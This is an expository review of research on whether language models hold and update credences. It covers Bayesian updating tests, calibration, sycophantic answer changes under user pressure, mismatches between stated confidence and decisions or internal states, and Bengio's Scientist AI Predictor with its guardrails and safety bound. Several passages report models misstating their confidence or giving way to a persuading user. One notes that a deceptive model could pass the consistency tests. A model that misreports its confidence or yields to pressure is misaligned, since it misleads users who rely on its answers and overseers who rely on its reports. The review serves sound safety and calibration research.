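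A posterior can be wrong because the prior was wrong or because the revision was. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two by showing models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' theorem as the flips accumulated, and most of their deviations came from poor priors. Telling a model how the coin was biased had less influence than showing it the flips.

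### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

When someone can compute the correct posterior, they can also use it as a training target. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. According to He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) in *Martingale Score*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues found that models did not follow Bayes' theorem when updating their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. They then fine-tuned the models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

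Suppose a user chooses a cheap morning flight over an expensive evening one. The user may care about price or may want to leave early. An ideal reasoner raises its credence in both explanations and waits for more choices. A model that learns from the ideal reasoner's predictions learns how much one choice should change its credences, which it would not learn from examples that only reveal the user's true preference.

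The method needs a reasoner to imitate, and that reasoner needs a list of possible preferences and a likelihood for each choice. He et al. note that attempts to make language models more Bayesian tend to need extra structures of this kind, which limits their practical use.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. If the correct posterior is p and the model reports q, the reward is 1 − (q − p)². A correct report therefore always earns the maximum, whereas Damani's reward depends on the actual outcome. This training made the models' stated probabilities more accurate, but only for problems in which the researchers know p.

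### Revision without a known likelihood

We can test how a forecaster revises its credences even though nobody knows exactly how much more likely a news report is if a bill will pass than if it won't. This is because conditionalisation implies the martingale property, which says that the forecaster's expected future credence equals its present one.

The engineer's test satisfies it. With a credence of 0.2 that there is a crack, the chance of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. A positive result would raise the credence to 0.6, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. The expected credence after the test is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as before. The expected-evidence check that Paleka and colleagues used applies the same logic to credences held at one time.

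He and colleagues turned the property into a measure, the Martingale Score, that uses only a model's credences before and after it reasons about a question. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes in credence, plotted against the first credence. Suppose the claims to which a model first gives 0.7 end up at 0.8 on average, and those at 0.3 end up at 0.2. Anyone who sees the first credence can then predict the direction of the change. The average change rises from −0.1 to 0.1 as the first credence rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive score means that the model tends to become more certain of whatever it already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

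Models from several companies were tested on forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum and whether a conference would accept a paper. Entrenchment was widespread across models, subjects and prompts. On forecasting questions, it was associated with worse Brier scores.

These credences came from a separate model, such as GPT-4o, which estimated how strongly each stage of the reasoning supported the claim. The models doing the reasoning did not state them. The results were similar with different judge models, but any judge may rate a firm conclusion as more confident than a tentative opening. Some of the apparent entrenchment could therefore come from how people and models write arguments.

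A good Bayesian can also fail the test if its priors are wrong. The martingale property holds for the changes a forecaster expects, which may differ from the changes that occur. Suppose the engineer gives every part a 20% chance of being cracked, but 40% of them are. Then 30% of tests come back positive, and the average credence after the test is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The engineer's credences drift upwards even though each revision follows Bayes' theorem exactly. A forecaster that ignores all evidence, however, passes the test because its credences never change.

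### Drift in repeated answers

Falck, Wang and Holmes had earlier used the martingale property to test whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024). They used simple artificial data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips. A model reads some data and then continues the sequence by itself. The continuation contains no new information about the coin, so if the model is Bayesian, its average prediction over many continuations should stay the same.

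Suppose a model sees six heads in ten flips and gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. If its average prediction rises to 70% after it generates twenty more flips itself, it gives different answers about the eleventh and thirty-first flips on the same evidence. The martingale property rules out this drift, and *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, a workshop version of the work by Falck and colleagues, explains that a model's predictions are ambiguous without it. They found violations and concluded that language models' learning from examples is not Bayesian in general. Their experiments used artificial data and models from 2024 or earlier.

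Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its previous answers in context, and recorded the probability it gave each option at every step. The average probabilities shifted considerably over about the first five answers and then settled. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt before the first step removed most of this early drift. So did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, and the two methods worked best together.

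Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures give reason to doubt their suggestion that the model has a coherent "true" belief that takes a few answers to emerge. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when it answered repeatedly without sampled answers in the prompt. If the settled probabilities are the model's true beliefs, those beliefs are much less accurate than its first response.

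More stable probabilities were not always better calibrated either. The table gives Llama's expected calibration error on three sets of questions.

| Method | General knowledge | School science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five samples in prompt | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five samples in prompt | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

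Adding the sampled answers reduced drift on all three sets but made calibration worse on the common-sense questions. The fine-tuned model was better calibrated than direct answering on every set, but with one sampled answer in the prompt instead of five, its error on school science was 0.194, higher than without any of these methods. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration.

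### Pressure from a user

In a real conversation, the accumulated text also includes what the user says. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions, then tried to persuade each one to change its answer in a follow-up message. They measured calibration separately for the first and second responses.

Llama 3.1 8B became much more overconfident after the message. When the researchers estimated its confidence from the probability of the text it wrote, its calibration error rose from 0.064 to 0.264 on trivia questions and from 0.073 to 0.216 on science questions. The calibration error of its verbalised confidence on the trivia questions rose from 0.220 to 0.417. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, the error rose by about 10 percentage points for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3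 for Gemma 2 9B.

Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A user who took rising confidence as a sign that the objection had helped would often have been misled.

Losing some confidence after an objection can be reasonable. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. An objection is then half as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so the odds that it is right fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the credence falls to 0.67. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. In the experiment, the researchers chose the messages at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so the objection was no evidence, though the models had no way of knowing this.

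Calibration figures can't show whether a model revised its credence by the right amount. When a model changes its answer, its first and second confidence reports are about different propositions, so they are not a prior and a posterior for one claim. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user), avoids this problem by asking about one fixed outcome. It elicits the model's prior, calculates the posterior that Bayes' theorem implies, and compares this with the probability the model reports after the user gives an opinion.

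As their own remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to match the observed accuracy at each turn of the conversation. On the trivia questions, its calibration error for Llama was 0.050 before the persuasive message and 0.023 after it. The probe alone doesn't stop a model from abandoning a right answer, so the researchers also used its estimates and the model's first response to guide the model's choice of words. This kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable under repeated pressure, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give users of their commercial systems.

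## Whether stated credences match decisions and internal states

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance that a patient is ill and then advises against treatment. Whether the two answers conflict depends on how harmful each possible mistake is. If missing an illness is four times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, and the chance of illness is p, then withholding treatment has an expected harm of 4p and treating has an expected harm of 1 − p. Treatment is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 20%. If the model accepts these relative harms, its advice is inconsistent with the 30% it reported.

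Nobody knows how much weight a language model's advice implicitly gives to each kind of error. If its advice reflects a view that needless treatment is three times as bad as a missed illness, it should recommend treatment only when the probability of illness is above 75%, and advising against treatment at 30% makes sense. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore designed two tests that work without knowing these weights.

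Checking whether a model's stated credences match its decisions or internal states does not test calibration. If a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill and acts on that estimate, but 60% of them turn out to be ill, it is badly miscalibrated even though its stated credence explains its decisions.

### Testing reports against decisions

The first test is whether a model's reports include all the information about a patient's illness that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It treats 50 of the 100. If it chose those 50 at random, about 15 patients in each group should be ill. If 25 of the treated patients are ill and only 5 of the untreated ones, the model's decisions used information that its reports left out. The harms of treating a healthy patient or failing to treat an ill one,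 however large, can't explain this difference if they are the same for every patient.

A doctor might treat frail patients at a lower probability of illness because the illness would harm them more. If frail patients were also ill more often than others with the same reported probability, the doctor's decisions would fail the test. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that observation can't separate such preferences from beliefs, and they count both as beliefs. Rounding can also make decisions fail the test, since a model might act on 27% for one patient and 33% for another but report 30% for both.

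The second test is whether decisions shift consistently as the reported probability rises. Each of the three options (diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer) has a value between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average value of the model's choices should rise with its reported probability. The researchers don't know the options' values, so they search for those that maximize the smallest rise in this average between neighbouring groups of patients.

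For example, suppose patients are divided into three groups by the probability of illness a model reports. From the lowest group to the highest, the model diagnoses illness in 10%, 20% and 60% of patients and defers on 20%, 40% and 20%. With values of 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.75 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out, the group averages are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The smallest rise between groups is 0.25, so the model passes. Because the test assumes nothing about preferences, a model that consistently diagnosed illness in the patients it considered healthy would also pass.

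Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its answers could have come from a decision-maker who held the reported probabilities and chose rationally, apart from some randomness. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those credences, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

### Results on four diagnosis tasks

The researchers used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two statistical models that a pediatrician had built for fever and crying. For each task, they sampled 200 cases and ran each case five times. The language models gave a probability in one session and a decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other.

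The table shows how much the squared error in predicting a patient's true condition fell when the researchers used the model's decision as well as its reported probability. If the reported probability contained everything relevant, the reduction should be about zero. A negative figure means the predictions got worse.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
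| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

In a separate statistical test, the decisions carried information beyond the reported credences in all 16 combinations of model and task. But the improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only eight, so the extra information may often be too slight to matter. The paper concludes that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where all four models' decisions carried a good deal of information that their reports did not.

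Recalibrating the reports did not solve the problem. Recalibration turns every reported 30% into the same new number, so it can't separate patients with the same reported probability.

The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, decisions shifted consistently with the reported probability by a margin clearly above zero. In six more, the results were compatible with decisions that never shifted the wrong way, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

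Yamin and colleagues also ran a version of the expected-evidence check. The models' reports were usually much less coherent than predictions from a simple statistical model, and doing well on the decision tests did not guarantee doing well on this check. A model's reports can apparently be a fair guide to its decisions even when they are inconsistent with each other.

The decisions in these tests were only text, and no patient depended on them. A model working in a hospital with tools and instructions might behave differently.

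### How a model produces a confidence figure

Researchers can also learn where a stated probability comes from by intervening in the computation that produces it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) does this, mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The paper tests whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or already does so while answering and stores the result.

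A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at any point can't depend on later text. In this experiment, the request for a confidence rating came after the answer. The researchers therefore examined the activations at the line break just after the answer, where nothing in the text so far indicated that a request would follow.

Adding a "high confidence" pattern to the activations at the line break raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a "low confidence" pattern lowered it. Making the same change one token later had no effect. The researchers also copied the line break's activations from a question the model was unsure about to one it was sure about. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying between two questions the model was similarly confident about had much less effect.

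They then blocked information from reaching the position where the model states its confidence. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but made no difference with a longer one, perhaps because the information could take other routes.

These results suggest that Gemma mostly retrieves a confidence estimate it has already computed. The estimate reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Even so, the average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

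In most of the experiments, the researchers told the model not to reason before rating its answer. Qwen2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, the reasoning model Magistral Small gave similar results. The researchers think retrieval is the main mechanism but not necessarily the only one.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

Even if a model computes its confidence early, something may distort the number before the model writes it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such distortion in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced a model's confidently wrong answers with the right ones, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asked for its confidence again. In some cases, the model reported much lower confidence in the right answer than it had in its own wrong one.

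The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network pushed the model towards high numbers. About 3,000 connections, out of more than half a million, accounted for most of the effect. Removing them reduced the model's internal preference for high over low numbers by 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were the same across different sets of questions.

Adjusting the ten most important components also improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111. Llama's fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at one strength of adjustment and to 0.020 at a slightly higher strength. But the higher strength worsened Llama's Brier score on the same questions from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration error improved, this suggests that the stronger adjustment reduced resolution.

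### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model might contain good information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

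The similarity between the model's confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26, by a slightly different measure, when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar therefore recommend asking for the answer and the confidence separately.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information needed for good calibration but don't use it in their reports. Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because two probes can have perpendicular directions and still always agree. This happens, for example, when one probe reads only the first of two activations, the other reads only the second, and the two activations always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar report further geometric analyses that support their view.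 But the accuracy probe, like earlier probes, learned from answers labeled right or wrong, so part of its success comes from information the researchers supplied.

The evidence that the confidence direction affects reports is stronger. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 18%. The researchers used this method to adjust each report towards the accuracy probe's estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

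*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) applies a related method to the newer Gemma 4 31B. It builds one direction from token probabilities and another from verbalised confidence. It then separates what the two share from what is unique to each, so that researchers can test the effects of the unique parts.

### Faithful wording in reasoning models

Models also express confidence through wording, such as "clearly" or "perhaps". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the wording of a model's reasoning matched the model's internal confidence. A second model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. If a step has decisiveness D and internal confidence C, its faithfulness is 1 − |D − C|. For example, a step with decisiveness 0.9 and internal confidence 0.6 scores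 0.7.

Seven models answered five sets of reasoning questions, ranging from easy to very hard. Training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers estimated internal confidence. When QwQ-32B answered a set of very hard expert questions, its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.545. Its estimated internal confidence was 0.820 when the researchers combined token probabilities with hidden activations, 0.607 when they used token probabilities alone, and 0.700 when they sampled ten continuations of the reasoning and counted how many agreed with the original step. The wording greatly understated the model's confidence by the first estimate but nearly matched it by the second.

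The methods also ranked the models' faithfulness differently. On average, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored higher than QwQ-32B on the first two methods and lower on the third. Part of the difference comes from how the scores are scaled. The token-probability method produces a number with no upper limit, which the researchers divide by eight and cap at 1. Dividing by ten would have given the same models different faithfulness scores.

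Faithfulness is also separate from calibration. QwQ got only 11% of the expert questions right, so wording that more closely matched its internal confidence of 0.820 could have misled readers more.

### Do language models have credences?

These studies compare reported credences with decisions, activations or repeated samples. Whether any of these reveals a credence is both a philosophical and an experimental question.

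Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who say a model is 75% confident usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their uncertainty, and recognise that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. The distinction between honesty and calibration makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to report or misreport.

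Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the activations carry information about truth. But that information might be part of some other state, such as a desire that happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might represent only true and false, not degrees of confidence.

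They also doubt that current methods would measure credences correctly if models had them. A single stated probability is partly a matter of chance, because a model selects its words at random from a distribution. Repeated sampling reveals the distribution, but the user can change it with a setting called temperature, which doesn't affect what the model knows. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "true" a probability of 75% and "false" 25%, which is odds of 3 to 1. At 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%, and at 2 they become about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

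Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, may avoid this distortion. But they still see no established mechanism that would make a model's credences show up reliably in its answers. Kumaran and colleagues have since found part of a possible mechanism, an internal state that forms before the model is asked for its confidence and affects the confidence it reports. Their experiments cover only a model's confidence in its own answers, though, and not its credences in other propositions.

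The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability and stays the same when someone rewords a claim.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
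- **Use.** The model uses it as a belief in producing its output, so altering it changes the output in a suitable way.

All four can be met to different degrees, and no single one is enough. One earlier probe classified more than 80% of common facts correctly, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent and accurate on many tests without being the model's own belief.

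Miao and Ungar's two directions each meet only some of these standards for a credence. The confidence direction affects what the model says, and a version built only from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, but it predicts accuracy poorly. The accuracy direction tracks success, but according to Miao and Ungar, the model doesn't use it in its reports. The decision tests by Yamin and colleagues provide behavioral evidence about whether a model uses a credence, but they don't identify any internal representation.

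Herrmann and Levinstein do not require a model to conditionalise, since philosophers disagree about whether even people must. They think attributing beliefs to language models would probably not be helpful if no representation meets the four conditions.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the norms don't apply to something without beliefs, such as a toaster. They conclude that the norms apply to some language models but not to others.

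They start from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. A model trained only to predict text succeeds by matching its training data, so even if it builds an internal picture of the world, that picture can be false without being defective, as long as it predicts the text well. On this view, the model's internal states are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard for success, and the model may then have beliefs to which the norms apply.

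Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar-sounding argument, that a model can't track truth because its goal is to predict text. A system may track truth as a means to another goal, as humans do even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because their argument concerns what makes an internal state defective, not what it represents. Training with human feedback poses a harder problem for them, because it also rewards answers that people like, so it is unclear when truth becomes the standard. Truth would more clearly be the standard under Damani's reward, which depends directly on whether answers are right.

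The dispute affects how to interpret the earlier results of Imran and colleagues, who tested models that had learned only to predict text. On Hofweber's view, these models' weak updates may not have been irrational, even though they departed from Bayes' theorem.

### Calibrated reports without credences

The findings about calibration hold even if language models have no credences, because calibration depends only on how reported probabilities compare with outcomes. Researchers can measure it for a weather program without believing that the program has a mind. Users can still rely on well-calibrated forecasts, and recalibration still works if the pattern of errors persists. The argument for Damani's reward also holds, because p in the formula can stand for the actual chance that an answer is right.

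Incoherence and incorrect updating are also still practical defects, although it no longer makes sense to call the model irrational for them. A user gets conflicting advice if the model's stated chances of a bill passing and failing add up to 120%. An engineer who enters a positive test result needs the model to return the correct updated probability of 0.6, whether or not that number reflects a belief in the model.

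If a model had no internal confidence, claims that it misreports its confidence would be wrong, and the "true" belief that Kim and colleagues suggest emerges after several answers would not exist. Yamin and colleagues' result would still matter in practice, because someone who sees only the reported probability would miss information that could be inferred from the model's decision.

Credences would matter more for predicting what a model will do in untested situations. If the same credence guided a model's reports and its decisions, agreement between them on one task would give researchers more reason to expect agreement on another. Either way, calibration varies so much between subjects that users need to test a model on their own kind of question.

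## Scientist AI: a system designed to report conditional probabilities

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a system from the start to report how probable statements are, instead of teaching this to a model that has learned to predict text. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design, called Scientist AI, and argue that its central component, the Predictor, would be accurate and unlikely to develop goals of its own. The argument is theoretical, and they don't present a trained Predictor.

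The design builds on two earlier projects. In 2024, Bengio and others studied a "Bayesian oracle" for judging whether an AI agent's planned action is dangerous when several theories about the world are plausible. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 given the evidence and another has 0.1, and the action has a 1% chance of causing harm under the first and a 50% chance under the second. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. The oracle instead picks the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, here the second, and uses its risk of 50%. With enough independent data, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the risk under the true theory.

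The first proposal for Scientist AI, in 2025, extended the idea from judging actions to answering questions in general. The system would generate hypotheses to explain its data and use them to calculate how probable an answer is.

### The target

The Predictor receives a statement y and a context x, and returns a number, Q(y|x). This number should approximate

Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations. P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, which might, for example, favour models with short descriptions. Pₙ is the posterior after conditioning P₀ on Dₙ. Every answer is therefore meant to be a credence in y conditional on x and all the data.

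In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. This is the probability that the statement is true, not a token probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual training rule for language models is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes them towards calibration, but only about the next token. A model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still give a high probability to a false statement that people often write.

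Training the Predictor is hard because nobody can compute Pₙ. Sun and colleagues could reward a model for matching the correct posterior because they had designed problems in which they knew it. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective that is zero when Q equals Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise, but they don't give a complete one.

### A disputed claim, from source to answer

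Suppose an investor who has bet against a bank's shares announces that the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. The bank's chief executive denies it.

The first step, **contextualisation**, turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements become factual records. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, the dataset contains "The investor stated on 3 March that the bank is insolvent" and "The chief executive stated on 4 March that it is not", which are both true. Recording the two claims themselves as facts would create a contradiction and leave no posterior to compute.

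Whether the bank is insolvent is a latent variable, which the data don't include but to which the Predictor must assign a probability. Suppose this probability would be 0.1 without the two statements. The investor would make the accusation with probability 0.6 if the bank were insolvent and 0.2 if it were not, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3. The chief executive would deny it either way, so the denial is not evidence. The odds of insolvency therefore rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which gives a posterior probability of 0.25.

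Developers then train the Predictor on the fixed dataset. Under a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, developers must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose they released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often. A version that announced a 90% chance of a bank collapse might be kept because its forecast frightened people into withdrawing their money, which caused the collapse. Developers may still add the events that followed a forecast to a later dataset, as ordinary records for a new training run.

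**Answering.** Someone now asks how likely the bank is to close before July. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use a second model, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that bear on the question, such as "The bank is insolvent". The Predictor gives each statement a probability. The system then samples which statements are true according to these probabilities, asks the Predictor the original question under each sampled set of assumptions, and averages the answers. If an insolvent bank has a 0.6 chance of closing and a solvent one a 0.04 chance, the average over many samples approaches

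0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.18.

As in the expected-evidence check, a direct answer of 0.30 would mean that at least one of the Predictor's numbers was wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier models, which have had no such training, already give matching answers by the two routes. The Explainer's statements also show the user how the system arrived at its number, but they aren't independent evidence for it, since the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

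**Releasing or withholding.** A program called the scaffold decides whether to release the number, since publishing it could affect the bank. Suppose publishing a forecast of q raises the chance of closure from 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.4q. Publishing 0.18 would then raise the chance to about 0.25, so the forecast would be too low. The scaffold looks for a number that remains correct after publication, which here is the solution to q = 0.18 + 0.4q, or 0.30.

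A guardrail then uses the Predictor to compare the chance of a designated harm with and without the release of the forecast. If the harm is the bank's closure, the chance is 0.30 with the release and 0.18 without it. The corresponding log-odds are −0.85 and −1.52, so releasing the forecast raises the log-odds by 0.67. If the designers set the limit on this increase at 0.5, the system withholds the forecast and outputs "noprediction". This rule assumes that silence is safe, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

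Both 0.18 and 0.30 are conditional credences in the bank's closure, the first supposing that the system stays silent and the second that it publishes. The design treats publication as an action imposed from outside, as when the lobbyist in the earlier example forces a committee to approve a bill. Supposing that the system publishes can therefore change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones. For example, supposing that it publishes a 30% forecast doesn't raise the probability that the bank was already insolvent in March.

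Sometimes several forecasts would remain correct after publication. If depositors panic only when the published forecast is above 50%, for example, either 18% or 90% might be correct once published. The scaffold then has to choose by an explicit, auditable rule, such as taking the forecast with the lower predicted harm. If no forecast would remain correct, it can choose the one that comes closest.

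### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues make four claims in support of the Predictor's accuracy. The first is that contextualisation gives the Predictor something definite to learn, because a record of what somebody said is true or false even when it is unclear whether what they said can be. Philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they agree that "The minister said that torture is wrong" can be. The guarantee of accuracy therefore covers only statements with a definite truth value, and it doesn't imply that the Predictor will discover moral truths.

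They next claim that latent variables lead the Predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it. For every recorded assertion of X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even on subjects where nearly all the data are people's statements. Bengio and colleagues assume that such facts will usually be central to the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many statements. For example, the bank's insolvency could explain an auditor's resignation, a regulator's letter and the investor's accusation.

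However, copying can also explain many statements at once. If fifty websites repeat the investor's accusation, they provide little more evidence than the investor did. The Predictor will be badly overconfident if it treats them as fifty independent reports. The sources and dates in the records should help it recognise copying, but they don't guarantee that it will.

This claim also assumes that "The bank is insolvent" has the same meaning in the Predictor as it does for the person asking. Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a representation that tracks what most Westerners believe rather than what is true shows how this could fail. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory statements in the data, but they present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

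If the data can in principle determine whether a statement is true, the Predictor's answers should approach those of the ideal posterior as data and computation increase. But many statements concern things that nobody will ever observe, such as whether the chief executive believed his own denial. For these, Bengio and colleagues consider statements about the posterior itself, such as "Pₙ assigns less than 0.3 to the claim that the chief executive was lying", which is either true or false given the prior and the data.

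Suppose the Predictor gives that claim a probability of 0.20. If its error is at most 0.05, then Pₙ is at most 0.25 and the statement is true. If the error could be 0.15, Pₙ might be as high as 0.35 and the statement could be false. A user can therefore make decisions that depend on a threshold if they allow a margin for error. The margin covers only the difference between the Predictor and Pₙ, so this method establishes how strongly the evidence supports the claim, but not whether the chief executive lied.

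Finally, they claim that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare. Average calibration can't ensure this, because a calibrated forecaster can lack resolution. Suppose a guardrail gives each of 1,000 answers a 1% chance of causing harm, and ten do. If the available evidence made harm almost certain for those ten and almost impossible for the other 990, the guardrail was calibrated on average but failed on the ten answers it was meant to catch.

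Bengio and colleagues therefore also require what they call epistemic caution. For any small number ρ, the Predictor makes an error of this kind if

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ is below 1 − ρ, or
- Q is below ρ/2 while Pₙ is above ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor must not report more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. All ten harmful answers in the example violate the second condition. A Predictor that always answered 50% would never violate either condition, so caution is useful only together with the requirement that Q approach Pₙ.

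To prove that confident mistakes become rare, Bengio and colleagues note that each one requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and Pₙ. They then assume that, for the questions people actually ask, the share with a gap that large shrinks to zero as training continues. They don't show that any practical training method would achieve this. Getting from Pₙ to the truth also requires assuming that the prior includes a correct causal model, the data are informative, and the same causal laws hold in the past and the future.

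Even if all this holds, the system can still give confident wrong answers to a small share of questions. This matters more if someone deliberately looks for those questions, and Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis.

### The safety bound in outline

The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. The bound is

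probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and one misunderstanding could produce many errors. For example, a Predictor that didn't recognise gradual manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies.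 Bengio and colleagues count systematic misunderstandings that lead to the designated harm as dangerous but argue that such misunderstandings should be rare.

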